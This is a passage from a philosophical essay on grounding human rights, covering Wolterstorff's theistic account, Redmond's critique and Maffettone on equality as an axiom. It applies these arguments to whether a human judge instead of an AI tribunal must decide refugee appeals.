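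*Against Wolterstorff's Theistic Attempt to Ground Human Rights* (Redmond, 2017) traces how Wolterstorff revised that proposal. He at first compared God's love to a boy's attachment to an ugly stuffed animal. He later conceded that such love explains only why harming a person wrongs God, not why it wrongs the person. So he turned to God's desire for friendship. He imagined a lonely and much-loved king who chooses a few of his subjects as friends. If someone sneers "Big deal!" at one of them, the friend has a right to be angry, and Wolterstorff infers that the king's choice has given the friend new worth.

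Redmond supposes that the man has won a car instead. The same sneer would wrong him in the same way, but nobody thinks a car increases his worth as a person. The sneer is wrong because he already deserved respect and something good had happened to him. The example is convincing, and it leaves Wolterstorff without a reason to think that divine friendship confers worth.

Even a successful account of God's love would not settle who should judge. God could presumably love a conscious machine if he chose to. To guard against arbitrary choices, Wolterstorff's later account adds that human beings, unlike crocodiles, have a nature that makes friendship with God possible. But this relies again on human nature, which he had found inadequate by itself. A God who loves the appellant might also want her to have whichever tribunal is least likely to send her to her death.

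The hidden-premise objection depends on a contrast between secular and theistic accounts of worth, and that contrast is weaker than it looked. Wolterstorff says that he has not shown theism to be true, only that it could ground human rights. Someone who relies on his account must also believe that God exists and loves everyone equally, which is at least as controversial as the belief that people are equal. This does not vindicate the secular account, since both accounts may fail to explain why people matter.

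### The three standards applied

The objection's force also depends on how strictly one understands "secular". The table applies the three standards to five reasons for insisting on a human decider, each of which would complete the four-step argument in its own way. The religious reason is included for comparison.

| Why a human being must decide | No theology | Public reason | No contested view of human nature |
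|---|---|---|---|
| God delegated moral authority to human beings | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Respect for a person requires a conscious being who can recognise her worth | Passes | Doubtful | Fails |
| We should side with our own species | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Citizens should face judges who are their equals | Passes | Passes, for citizens | Disputed |
| Someone must answer to her for applying the announced law | Passes | Passes | Passes, if answering takes only ordinary adult abilities |

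A defender who only wants to avoid theology has many arguments to choose from. Public reason is a stricter standard. Susienka's argument might meet it if people of different faiths could accept her account of respect, but not if it depends on a particular theory of consciousness. Answerability better meets this standard, because both believers and atheists expect officials to answer for their decisions, and every legal system already assumes that ordinary adults can understand a rule and commit to applying it.

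That modest assumption also lets the argument from answerability meet the strictest standard, because its defenders need no theory of what makes human beings special. They must still show that the appellant has a legal right to a personal answer and that a machine cannot give one, and a critic may dispute both claims. The argument also would not exclude a future machine that could make commitments and stand by them.

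### Is a disputed premise a defect?

Maffettone (2018) calls moral equality a peculiar sort of axiom, because axioms are supposed to be self-evidently true and this one is self-evidently controversial. But if someone keeps asking "why?", the defense of any ethical argument will end at a premise that nothing more certain supports, go in a circle, or continue forever. This includes religious arguments, since a critic can ask why anyone ought to obey God. Rejecting arguments because their starting points are disputed would therefore mean rejecting every moral argument.

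The objection would also defeat the case for an AI tribunal. Supporters of such a tribunal say that the state should choose one that wrongly refuses 10 people over one that wrongly refuses 100. This assumes that each of those people matters, that a refugee's life counts for as much as a citizen's convenience, and that sending someone home to die wrongs her. Rashdall would have denied some of these assumptions. So a minister cannot use the hidden-premise objection to defend an AI tribunal, because the best argument for the tribunal depends on the same belief in human worth as the argument for a judge.

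Disagreement about a premise is a problem when the people an argument is meant to persuade reject the premise and have been given no reason to accept it. Both sides of the dispute over AI judges accept equality, but supporters of the machine deny that respect for the appellant requires a human being to decide, and nobody has given them a reason to accept that claim. Belief in God would not supply one. A bishop and an atheist who both wanted a human judge to hear her appeal would each still have to explain to the minister why a more accurate machine would not be good enough.
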